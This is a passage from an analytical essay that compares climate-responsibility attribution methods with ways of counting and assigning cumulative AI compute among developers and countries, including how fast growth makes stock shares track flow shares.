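Methane shows what happens when a pollutant lacks these properties. Because it lasts only about a decade, the amount in the air from a steady source levels off. In a simple model, it settles at

methane in the air = yearly emissions × average lifetime

If a gas has an atmospheric lifetime of ten years, a country that emits a million tonnes of it a year ends up with about 10 million tonnes in the air. The amount reaches that level within about 50 years, and another century of the same emissions adds almost nothing, although the country's cumulative emissions triple. If the country then stops emitting, 3.7 million tonnes remain after ten years and less than 0.1 million after 50.

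Temperature responds more slowly than the amount of methane in the air, because the ocean takes time to warm and cool, but methane's warming still comes mainly from recent emissions. A tonne of methane emitted in 1925 and one emitted in 2025 therefore have different effects on today's temperature, so it matters a great deal when each country emitted.

Halving the world's carbon dioxide emissions would slow warming to about half its speed, whereas halving its methane emissions would reduce the warming from methane. The IPCC's *Cross Chapter Box 2*, from its report on 1.5°C of warming, illustrates a way to account for this difference by counting a falling rate of methane emissions as negative emissions of carbon dioxide. The usual 100-year weighting instead counts steady methane emissions as though they kept adding warming. If the world reached net zero for all greenhouse gases under that weighting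 and stayed there, temperatures would therefore peak and then decline.

When a harm depends on the current rate of an activity, an actor's share of that rate measures its contribution better than its share of the cumulative total. Methane and carbon dioxide are therefore equally relevant precedents for AI compute until someone shows which one it resembles.

### Damage need not be proportional to warming

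People seek compensation for floods, failed harvests and deaths, which may not increase in proportion to warming. The IPCC says, for instance, that abrupt changes such as much faster melting of the Antarctic ice sheet are possible, and that unlikely but very damaging outcomes become more probable as the planet warms.

Suppose that damage equals warming squared, and that A and B each caused 1°C, with A emitting first. Total warming is 2°C and total damage is 4. Without A, warming would have been 1°C and damage 1, so A's emissions account for 3 of the 4 units, or 75%. The same is true of B, so the two shares sum to 150%. This method is the "but for" test from law, which considers how much of the harm would have happened but for one party's actions.

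Assigning damage in the order of emission gives a different answer. A's degree raised damage from 0 to 1, or 25% of the total, and B's raised it from 1 to 4, or 75%. These shares do sum to 100%, but B's is three times A's for the same emissions.

One way to avoid both problems is to average over the possible orders. A causes 25% of the damage if it goes first and 75% if it goes second, so its share is 50%. Game theorists call this average a Shapley value. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) uses it to separate the effects of factors such as carbon dioxide, ice sheets and vegetation in climate models. With n factors there are 2ⁿ combinations, or about a million for 20 factors, so researchers have to work from a sample.

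Another approach, the marginal method, calculates the damage one extra tonne would do today, attributes that amount to every tonne emitted, and scales the results so that they sum to the actual damage.

| Method | A's share | B's share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one party and keep the other ("but for") | 75% | 75% | 150% |
| Go by date | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Average over both orders (Shapley) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
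| Marginal rate, scaled to the total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The last two rows matter to anyone who wants to divide damage by cumulative emissions. If damage depends only on total emissions, the scaled marginal method assigns each party a share of damage equal to its share of emissions, whatever the shape of the damage curve. The Shapley method does the same when damage is proportional to the square of warming, but not in general. If damage were proportional to the cube of warming, the Shapley method would assign a party with 25% of emissions about 30% of the damage. So dividing damage by cumulative emissions can still be defended when the relation between warming and damage is curved, but anyone who proposes that rule has to argue for it over the others.

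Thresholds make responsibility harder to assign. Suppose A and B each cause 1°C of warming. If an ice sheet collapses once warming passes 1.5°C, removing either contribution would have saved it, so each is 100% responsible under the "but for" test. If it collapses at 0.8°C, removing only one contribution would not have saved it, so neither is responsible under the same test.

### How attribution researchers divide warming and damage

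The choice of attribution method makes the least difference for warming itself, because its relation to cumulative emissions is almost linear. Researchers studied how to attribute responsibility in detail after Brazil proposed, during the Kyoto Protocol negotiations, that countries' targets should reflect their contributions to warming. In *Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change*, Trudinger and Enting (2005) compared seven methods and preferred two, the marginal method and the time-slice method. The time-slice method runs a climate model with emissions stopping at successive dates and attributes each increase in warming from one run to the next to the emissions between those dates.

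In Enting's version of the marginal method, country j's contribution is

contribution of j = sum over all years t of S(t) × E(j, t)

where E(j, t) is what the country emitted in year t, and S(t) is the effect on today's temperature of one extra tonne emitted that year. S is the same for every country, so two countries with equal totals can differ only because they emitted at different times.

Trudinger and Enting found that the methods typically differed by up to a few percent, with the largest differences for regions whose emissions history was far from the average. These differences were about a fifth as large as those from other choices, such as which climate model to use and which gases to count. Mistakes can distort results more than any of these choices. Enting estimated that errors in Brazil's original model had exaggerated the United Kingdom's contribution by a factor of about three,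 and noted that people still occasionally quoted the result as fact. *Calculating historical contributions to climate change* argues that even the decision to include nonlinear effects, instead of using a simplified linear model, is political.

Extreme weather shows the double counting much more clearly. In 2017 Friederike Otto and colleagues examined a heatwave in Argentina in the summer of 2013–14, which climate change had made about five times more likely. They used two statistical methods to calculate how likely it would have been without the emissions of one country or region. World Weather Attribution's *Assigning historical responsibilities for extreme weather events* reports that emissions since 1850 from the EU raised the likelihood by 37% and those from the United States by 28%. Inside Climate News' *How Responsible Is Each Country When an Extreme Climate Event Strikes?* gives the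 same figure for the EU but 34% for the United States, 21% for China and 18% for India.

*Assigning historical responsibility for extreme events*, a summary from the climateprediction.net project, gives the EU's range of 19–60% alongside the 400% increase from all human emissions. The EU's 37% is measured from a world that still contains everyone else's emissions, while the 400% is measured from a world without any human emissions. Dividing 37 by 400 would therefore wrongly suggest that the EU was responsible for about 9% of the increase.

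Removing all human influence would cut the risk by 80%, to a fifth of its level. Removing only the EU's emissions would divide it by 1.37, a fall of 27%. The same calculation gives 25% for the United States (using the higher figure), 17% for China and 15% for India. Those four falls sum to about 85%, or about 82% with the lower American figure. Either sum exceeds the 80% for all human emissions, even though it excludes the rest of the world. The estimates are rough, but they follow the same pattern as the squared-damage example, so anyone using "but for" shares of this kind to divide a bill would have to scale them down.

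Monetary damages have proved more predictable, at least in one large study. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated the economic losses from extreme heat that 111 fossil fuel and cement producers caused between 1991 and 2020. They ran a simple climate model with all the world's emissions, then again without one company's carbon dioxide and methane. They converted the difference in global temperature into changes in each region's five hottest days of the year, then used past data on heat and economic growth to estimate the lost income. To capture uncertainty, they repeated the loss calculation 10,000 times.

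The companies together caused $28 trillion in losses, with a 90% range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Chevron caused about 0.025°C of the warming in 2020 and $1.98 trillion of the losses. Applying TCRE to the roughly 52 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that Chevron's products released between 1920 and 2020 gives almost the same warming, 0.023°C.

Losses rose almost in a straight line with emissions, by $834 billion for each percentage point of the world total since 1850. This is weaker evidence of proportional damage than it looks, because removing a small emitter would give a nearly straight line even if damage rose with the square of emissions. In that case, removing 1% of emissions would cut damage by about 2%, and removing 5% would cut it by just under 10%. Better evidence is that the losses from separate emitters add up to roughly the losses from the group. The five largest companies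 caused $9.4 trillion in losses when Callahan and Mankin removed them one at a time, and about $9 trillion when they removed all five together. State-owned and investor-owned companies each caused about $14 trillion, which matches the $28 trillion for all the companies combined.

However, the order of emissions does matter for these losses. Saudi Aramco's products released 17% more carbon dioxide than Chevron's over the century to 2020, but caused only about 4% more damage. This is probably because more of Chevron's emissions came early and so added to the heat throughout the 30 years in which Callahan and Mankin counted losses. An emitter that started earlier has been causing damage for longer than one with equal emissions that started later, even though both may have contributed equally to today's temperature.

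The results also become much less certain for single events. Chevron's estimated contribution to losses from the 2010 Russian heatwave ranges from a gain of $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. The start date also changes the losses attributed to a company, even when its percentage of emissions stays the same. A company responsible for 5% of emissions caused $4.2 trillion in losses if the count begins in 1850, $3.3 trillion if it begins in 1977, when ExxonMobil first made a successful projection of global warming, and $2.5 trillion if it begins in 1990. Callahan and Mankin leave the choice of start date to lawyers, judges and juries.

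## How cumulative AI compute can be counted and assigned

AI compute has no equivalent of the fuel records that let researchers reconstruct national emissions back to 1850. Companies rarely disclose how many operations they perform. Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, which infers them from chip sales, electricity capacity, financial filings and the technical details that developers release. Its databases cover several quantities, so anyone calculating a share of cumulative AI compute must first choose which one to use as the total.

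| Total | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of published models | The run that produced each released model | Experiments, failed runs, unreleased models and inference |
| All research and training compute | Final runs, experiments, failed runs, synthetic data and unreleased models | Running models for users |
| Training plus inference | Everything a developer computes to build its models and run them | Other AI work, such as choosing which advertisements to show |
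| Chips delivered | The computing capacity of all AI chips sold, whatever they run | How long and how hard anyone has run them |

### Final training runs of published models

Epoch AI's AI Models database records each model's publication date, its country of affiliation and, where possible, its training compute. One way to estimate training compute is from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × top speed of each × fraction of top speed achieved × time

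Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a data center in Arizona, that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. If the chips achieved 30% of their top speed, the low ends of those ranges give about 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high ends about 4.2 × 10²⁶. The high estimate for this one run is more than four times the low one, a far wider uncertainty than the 5% or 10% for a country's fossil emissions.

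Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, adds up the compute estimates for notable models by publication year and country. If a model has developers in several countries, Poleg divides its compute equally among them. The United States and China account for nearly all of the total.

A model without an estimate counts as zero in this sum, so a developer can shrink its share by publishing less. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), data on closed frontier models has been limited since early 2025, so the gaps now include some of the largest training runs. China's share may also be lower because Poleg's chart covers only models that meet a test of notability, which Epoch AI found Chinese models have historically been less likely to meet.

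### Experiments, failed runs and unreleased models

Even a complete list of final runs would miss most of the compute that goes into developing models. Before a final run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates synthetic data (material that a model produces for training) and trains models that it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that 9.6% of this spending went to the final runs behind released models.

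The $5 billion comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI was spreading its research costs over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research spending $2 billion. A longer period would increase that amount and further reduce the final runs' share. The figures also include projections for the last quarter of the year.

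Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two smaller Chinese developers, which disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 12.3% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because a single video model accounts for about 40% of the company's training compute, and Denain and Wu could only estimate that model's cost as between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model, the share falls to about 12%.

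All these figures are in dollars. A dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run, because chips sit idle while researchers fix errors or wait between jobs. If OpenAI's experiments used their chips half as efficiently as its final runs, the final runs would account for about 18% of the operations instead of 9.6%, and most of the compute would still have gone to experiments.

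Counting only final training runs distorts developers' shares unless every developer spends the same fraction of its development compute budget on them. Taken at face value, the figures for OpenAI and MiniMax imply that such a count gives MiniMax more than twice as much weight as OpenAI per dollar of development compute. Compute for final runs can also fall while total development compute rises. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, although developing GPT-5 probably took more in total. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

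### Training plus inference

OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, roughly a quarter of its compute budget. By 2025 the company split its compute about evenly between inference and development, so a count that excludes inference would now omit about half of it.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a dataset that estimates the capacity five leading developers had available, including rented chips. The estimates cover research, training and inference together. The last column of the table gives each developer's share of the five-company total, which is about 6.1 million H100e.

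| Developer | Capacity in December 2025 (million H100e) | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have ranked first. If the other four estimates are right, Google DeepMind's share could be between 18% and 36%. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are wide because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide chips among AI laboratories, cloud customers and other uses.

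These figures measure capacity at the end of one month, not cumulative use, and OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its power capacity for several years. OpenAI could have computed at most about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2025. Including 2024 raises this ceiling only to about 4 × 10²⁸, because OpenAI's fleet was much smaller that year.

There is some evidence that Anthropic's share of capacity overstates its share of past use. According to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025 was around 70% of OpenAI's, but Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic's cloud computing bill was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. Anthropic probably added much of its capacity late in the period. Prices may also have differed, so the bills are only a rough guide to the number of operations.

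A company can also transfer capacity to another company, but this doesn't change who used it in the past. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. A ranking by capacity in use would immediately count those chips under Anthropic, even though SpaceXAI had already been using them for its own models.

### Chips delivered

The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models (models that anyone can download), and systems for tasks such as recommending videos or choosing advertisements. Counting chips is the only method that covers all of these uses.

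Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many AI chips the major designers have sold or shipped, using sources such as company earnings. The cumulative total was about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, but only 16 million H100e were in operation if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that chip companies often record a sale when they deliver to a server manufacturer, before the final customer receives the chips.

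A count of chips includes those used for secret training runs, because a developer can hide what it is training more easily than it can hide the purchase of 100,000 chips. But it counts idle and busy chips equally, and it includes much computing that people worried about advanced AI may not care about. For example, Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and outside estimates from the middle of that year suggest that recommendation systems used about half of its compute.

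The unit of measurement creates another difficulty. An H100-equivalent (H100e) reflects a chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which uses short, imprecise numbers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, counts as only about 0.15 H100e but may be better than an H100 at inference because of its fast memory. The low weight is right for counting operations, since the H20 performs fewer of them, but misleading as a measure of how much AI service a country can provide.

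### Country shares by location, owner and user

Customs records provide the best estimate of where chips end up. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, mounting and connecting the finished silicon, so trade data can show where the chips go next. From these records and data on China's own production, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. According to a Taiwanese news report on the study, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips by number, but many were slower models.

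*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of large computing clusters, similarly found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China had 15%. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's total, so the customs estimate is probably more reliable.

Counting by owner gives China a much smaller share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25%. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest American owners, together held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. That 71% is close to the 72% located in the United States only by coincidence, since American companies outside the top five also own chips and the large ones often build data centers abroad.

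The 5% leaves out chips that smugglers brought into China in violation of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts these at a median of 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations:

- **Chips leaving legal channels.** Indictments and news reports allege that smugglers diverted nearly 300,000 H100e, with two alleged schemes making up about 90% of that. Epoch's researchers adjusted for false or overstated allegations and for smuggling that nobody has detected. They assumed that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of it, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The median result was about 530,000 H100e.
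- **Chips on sale in China.** The researchers multiplied the estimated number of sellers by the estimated volume each one handled, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median was about 700,000 H100e.

Trade statistics offer some independent support. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

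Smuggled chips are already in the world total because Nvidia recorded them as sales to other buyers. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips to China's holdings therefore raises its share from just over 5% to 8% or 9%. The full range of estimates gives a share of about 7% to 14%, and at the high end smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute. Small Chinese chipmakers add a further 1%. ChinaTalk estimates that they have sold about 200,000 H100e, which the ownership dataset omits because Huawei is the only Chinese manufacturer it covers.

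Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which current American export controls generally permit. ChinaTalk estimates that they had access to about 2.8 million H100e in all, or 14% of the world's total, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Rented capacity abroad accounts for about 1 million of this, much of it in Southeast Asia, and is the least certain part of the estimate. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what percentage of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would answer. Without the rented chips, its estimate falls to 1.8 million H100e, or 9%, close to the 10% from customs records. The two figures are close partly because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch's data.

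| How one measures China's share | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled chips | just over 5% |
| The same with the median estimate of smuggled chips | 8–9% |
| Chips that have ended up in China since 2022 | about 10% |
| Chips that Chinese companies can use, including those they rent abroad | about 14% |

Counting compute by location corresponds to counting territorial emissions, and counting it by use is closest to counting consumption emissions, although strictly the final consumer of AI is the person who asks the question. The choice of method matters far more for compute than for emissions. Moving from territorial to consumption accounts lowered China's share of cumulative emissions by about one percentage point, while its share of AI compute nearly triples between the lowest and highest rows of the table. Export controls help explain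 this, because they give Chinese companies a reason to use chips that they can't legally import.

A company's headquarters and its operations can also be in different countries. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, count the roles that countries play in the AI supply chain, such as designing or testing chips. Swiss companies fill nine of these roles, but operations in Switzerland fill only one. Vietnamese companies fill one, while operations in Vietnam fill four. Liu and Turobov caution that having a headquarters or facility in a country is not enough to show that its government is in control.

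### Principles for what to count

Regulators have already had to consider some of these problems, because several laws and proposals impose duties on developers whose models exceed a compute threshold. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles for the counting:

1. Count all the money and compute a developer spends on a project.
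2. Leave out whatever went into open resources that already existed.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available.
5. Require itemized reports that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

Casper and colleagues wrote these rules to determine how much compute went into one model, but a cumulative account of a developer's or country's compute must count every operation exactly once.

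The first principle suits a cumulative account well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommended a narrower count that excludes discarded branches of a project. Casper and colleagues object that developers could use this exclusion to hide much of their work. They concede that it can be hard to say which model a piece of basic research belongs to. That problem disappears in a cumulative account, since the research counts toward the developer's total whichever model it helped.

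The exemption for safety work is harder to carry over. It is meant to avoid discouraging developers from testing their models or training them to refuse criminal requests. Carbon accounts have no such exemption, and shouldn't, because a tonne of carbon dioxide from building a wind farm warms the planet as much as any other. Compute used to test a model for dangers, by contrast, arguably does not add to those dangers. But much safety work also makes models more useful, and a developer facing a large bill would have a strong incentive to describe its research as safety research. Casper and colleagues would require a justification that auditors could check.

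Their definition of development excludes running the finished model for customers, so a total that includes inference needs further rules.

### Rented chips and foreign data centers

When Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, Epoch counts them as Amazon's in its data on ownership and as Anthropic's in its data on use. Casper and colleagues would count them as Anthropic's, because they include compute that a developer buys from others. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so counting by owner would assign almost no compute to two of the largest developers. Adding the totals by owner and by user would count the same chips twice, just as adding Saudi Aramco's emissions to Saudi Arabia's counts the same oil twice.

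The user has the better claim to be the contributor, since it decides what the chips compute. The choice is less clear when a cloud company runs another company's model. Microsoft uses its own data centers to sell access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI receives part of the revenue but does not control the operation. Counting this compute as OpenAI's would raise its total by about 25%, and at most 50%.

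Using a data center abroad adds another country to which compute could be assigned. If an American laboratory trains a model in Abu Dhabi on chips that an Emirati company owns, the operations count toward the United Arab Emirates by location or owner, but toward the United States by user. If an American cloud company owned the chips, the operations would count toward the Emirates only by location.

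Counting compute by location is practical because customs officers can see chips but not who logs in to use them. But developers can move their work to other countries. A coal plant usually has to be within reach of the people who use its electricity, but a developer can train a model in one country and serve users in another. If only some countries charged for compute, a developer could rent chips in the others.

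Inference can involve even more countries. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) describes how American computing infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. When an American cloud company runs a Chinese model in Malaysia for a customer in Germany, the operations could be assigned to any of four countries, depending on whether they are counted by developer, owner, location or consumer. Assigning them to China would be hard to justify if the model's weights are open, because the developer doesn't control how the model is used and may not know about it.

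### Open weights and synthetic data

Suppose company A uses 100 units of compute to train a model and publishes the weights, and company B uses 2 units to fine-tune it, or train it further for a particular purpose. A cumulative account should assign 100 units to A and 2 to B. Assigning all 102 to B would count A's 100 units twice, giving a total of 202 when the companies used only 102. A regulator who wants to know how capable B's model is, however, might reasonably look at all 102 units.

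Casper and colleagues' second principle gives this result, because it exempts open resources that B obtained free from someone else. They suggest an exception that would still count resources the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the new project began. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, download it and report only the remaining compute. A cumulative account doesn't need this exception, since the company's total already includes its earlier training.

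Synthetic data raises the same problem of double counting. Developers often train a model on the output of a stronger "teacher" model, a technique called distillation. Casper and colleagues criticize DeepSeek for reporting that its V3 model cost less than $6 million, a figure that left out the cost of training the teacher. In a cumulative account, the compute used to train both models counts toward DeepSeek's total, because the company trained both.

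If the teacher model belongs to another company, the account should assign the teacher's training compute to that company and count only the generation of the data as new compute. That amount may be tiny. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models to train on. At Bornstein and Bedi's figure of just under 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an exchange of 750 tokens, generating them took about 10²² FLOP, or a thousandth of the lowest estimate for training OpenAI's GPT-4o. Even if the exchanges were 100 times longer, assigning them to MiniMax would add little to its total. MiniMax may have gained a great deal from the compute Anthropic had already used, but counting operations doesn't measure that gain.

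### Mergers and parent companies

SpaceX's purchase of xAI leaves open who is responsible for the computing operations xAI performed before the sale. Under the rule used in the Carbon Majors database, which assigns an acquired company's past emissions to its buyer, all of them would count as SpaceX's. This keeps operations in the total when a company disappears, but it would also make SpaceX responsible for AI training it had no part in.

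One also has to decide how much of a large company to include. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, around three times what Google DeepMind used. An account of AI developers would start with Google DeepMind's use rather than Google's total, which would be the starting point for an account of companies and includes chips that Google rents to other developers. Casper and colleagues treat several legal entities in a formal partnership as a single developer, so that companies can't stay below a threshold by splitting a project between them. That rule is incomplete for a cumulative account, because the partners would still have to agree on how to divide the total if the partnership ended.

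If a laboratory's past compute is assigned to the country where its current owner is headquartered, an acquisition can change national totals. For example, if an American company bought a British laboratory, all of the laboratory's past compute would move from Britain's total to America's. Territorial carbon accounts avoid this problem because a British factory's past emissions stay in Britain's total whoever buys the factory.

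## How growth rates change the gap between stock shares and flow shares

Much of the carbon dioxide in a country's cumulative total is decades old, while most of the computation in a large AI developer's total is probably less than a year old, because AI compute grows much faster than emissions. World carbon dioxide emissions are almost flat; the Global Carbon Project projects 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026, about 1% more than in 2025. AI compute grows by a factor of 2.5 to 5 each year, depending on what one counts. When a flow grows that fast, the newest year outweighs all the earlier ones together, and a party's stock share stays close to its flow share.

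### How much of the total comes from the latest year

Let F be the latest year's flow, and suppose the flow has multiplied by the same growth factor g every year for a long time. The flow a year earlier was F/g, the year before that F/g², and so on:

total = F + F/g + F/g² + F/g³ + …

Dividing this series by g gives the same series without its first term. So total − total/g = F, and therefore

latest year's part of the total = F / total = 1 − 1/g

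The same reasoning gives 1 − 1/g² for the latest two years.

| Growth factor (g) | Latest year's part | Latest two years' part | Period that supplied half the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 96% | last 5 months |
| 2.5 | 60% | 84% | last 9 months |
| 1.5 | 33% | 56% | last 21 months |
| 1.02 | 2% | 4% | last 35 years |

The top row uses growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 4 to 6 times a year. At those rates, the latest year would make up 75% to 83% of the cumulative total. The second row uses growth since 2024 in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter.

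For carbon dioxide, by comparison, the latest year's part is only about 1.6%, which is what steady growth of 1.6% a year would produce.

The formula assumes that g has been constant for a long time, but for AI chips it hasn't. Sales of new capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 before growth slowed to 2.5 times a year, so sales in earlier years were smaller than the formula assumes and the latest year makes up more of the stock. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If so, two-thirds of the stock at the end of that year was new, slightly more than the 60% in the table.

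The 80% figure needs more caution. The fivefold trend describes the size of the largest training runs, not total training compute. The total would also grow fivefold only if the number of large runs stayed the same and compute for smaller runs and experiments grew at the same rate. The trend may also have weakened. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from early 2026, says that capabilities had improved over the previous year "without much training compute growth".

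Even a large error in the annual growth factor g changes the latest year's share of cumulative compute only modestly, as long as growth stays fast. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which covers models up to May 2024, finds that training compute grew by a factor of 6.9 a year for frontier models released between 2010 and mid-2020, and by a factor of 4.2 a year after about 2018. The latest year's share is 86% at the higher rate and 76% at the lower one.

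### From the latest year to a party's share

If f is the latest year's part of the total, a party's stock share at the end of the year is

new stock share = (1 − f) × old stock share + f × flow share

Suppose a developer has performed 25% of all computation so far and performs 50% of the next year's. Let f be that year's share of the cumulative total at the end of the year. If f is 80%, the developer's stock share rises to 45%. If f is 1.6%, as it is for carbon dioxide, the developer's stock share rises to only 25.4%.

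The available figures for countries fit this pattern. The United States' share of AI compute was only six percentage points higher in the first half of 2026 than over the whole period since 2022. Its cumulative share of fossil carbon dioxide emissions is nearly twice its annual share.

Developers can also grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If both sustained those rates for a long time and spent equal amounts in some year, OpenAI's cumulative spending would be 1.5 times that year's spending and Anthropic's 1.33 times. Anthropic would then have 50% of their combined flow and 47% of their combined stock.

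### A check on OpenAI's fleet

OpenAI's computing capacity makes it possible to test the result on a single developer. On Epoch AI's estimates, the fleet grew from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. A convenient unit for the amount of use is the H100e-year, the computation available from one H100 over a year. If capacity grew at a steady exponential rate within each year, its average over the year was

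average capacity = (end − start) / ln(end / start)

This gives 0.21 million H100e-years for 2024 and 0.90 million for 2025. The 2025 figure is 81% of the two-year total.

Leaving out the years before 2024 slightly overstates 2025's share of cumulative use. Use grew 4.2-fold from 2024 to 2025. If it had grown at that rate in earlier years too, those years would add about 0.07 million H100e-years, and 2025's share would fall to 76% (1 − 1/4.2).

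The result holds up fairly well under other assumptions:

- **Uncertain capacity.** Across the 90% range for the end of 2025, with the other two estimates fixed, 2025's part of the two-year total lies between 77% and 83%.
- **A different method.** Epoch AI also estimated capacity from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, which gives 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.64 million at the end of 2025. With these figures, 2025's part is 79%.
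- **Uneven growth.** Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, wrote as OpenAI's chief financial officer that growth "does not move in a perfectly smooth line". If every chip OpenAI added in 2025 had arrived on the last day of the year, 2025's part would still be 64%. If they had all arrived on the first day, it would be 89%.
- **Idle chips.** Epoch AI does not model how busy the chips were. This makes no difference if they were equally busy in both years. If they were twice as busy in 2024 as in 2025, 2025's part would be 68%.

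Friar reports OpenAI's capacity as electrical power, which rose from 0.2 to 0.6 to about 1.9 gigawatts over the same period. By this measure, 2025's share is 76%. Power grew more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips perform more operations per watt.

### A newcomer catches up

Suppose an incumbent's annual flow has grown by a factor of g each year for a long time and is now F, and a newcomer matches that flow for one year. The newcomer's total is F and the incumbent's is F / (1 − 1/g). At g = 5, the incumbent's total is 1.25F, so the newcomer has 44% of their joint total. At g = 1.02, the incumbent's total is 51F, and the newcomer has about 2%.

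With 2% annual growth, the newcomer would need to match the incumbent for about 81 years to reach 44% of the stock, because the flow takes that long to multiply by five. The newcomer's share depends on the factor by which the flow has grown since the newcomer entered, and AI compute can grow by as large a factor in one year as a slow-growing industry does in a lifetime.

SpaceXAI, founded in 2023, is a real example of a newcomer. Epoch AI estimates that it had 203,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and roughly 620,000 a year later. Assuming smooth growth, it used about 370,000 H100e-years in 2025, or 29% of its and OpenAI's combined flow that year. Even with none of its use before 2025 counted, it would have 25% of their combined total for 2024 and 2025. A country that industrialized late could not come that close to an early emitter's cumulative total in a year or two.

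### A developer stops

Suppose a developer has performed half of all the world's training computation and then stops. If the world's cumulative total grows fivefold over the next year, the developer's stock share falls from 50% to 10%. After another year of the same growth, it falls to 2%.

This case assumes that other developers make up for the missing computation. If they only multiply their own totals by five each year, their half grows to 2.5 times the old world total in the first year. The stopped developer's half doesn't change, so the world total triples. The stopped developer would then have 17% of the total after one year and 4% after two.

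A country that stops emitting carbon hardly changes its share of cumulative emissions in the short term. If the United States had emitted nothing in 2026 and the world had still emitted the projected 43.3 billion tonnes, the American share would have fallen from 20.4% to 20.1%.

After the developer stops, its total of past operations stays the same, and its share falls only because others add so many more. A charge of a fixed amount per past operation would therefore leave its bill unchanged. Dividing a fixed sum among developers in proportion to their stock shares would instead cut its bill by four-fifths within a year in the fivefold case, so a developer that expected to leave the industry would gain a great deal from delay.

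### Growth ends

The latest year's share of the total falls only gradually after growth stops. Suppose annual computation grows fivefold each year for a long time and then stays at F. The total is 1.25F when growth ends, and each flat year adds another F.

| Flat years so far | Total | Latest year's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25F | 80% |
| 1 | 2.25F | 44% |
| 2 | 3.25F | 31% |
| 5 | 6.25F | 16% |
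| 10 | 11.25F | 9% |

If annual AI compute stopped growing, the latest year's share of the cumulative total would take about 60 years to fall to 1.6%, the figure for carbon dioxide. But stock and flow shares could be far apart long before then. When the latest year makes up 9% of the total, a developer's stock share moves less than a tenth of the way toward its new flow share each year.

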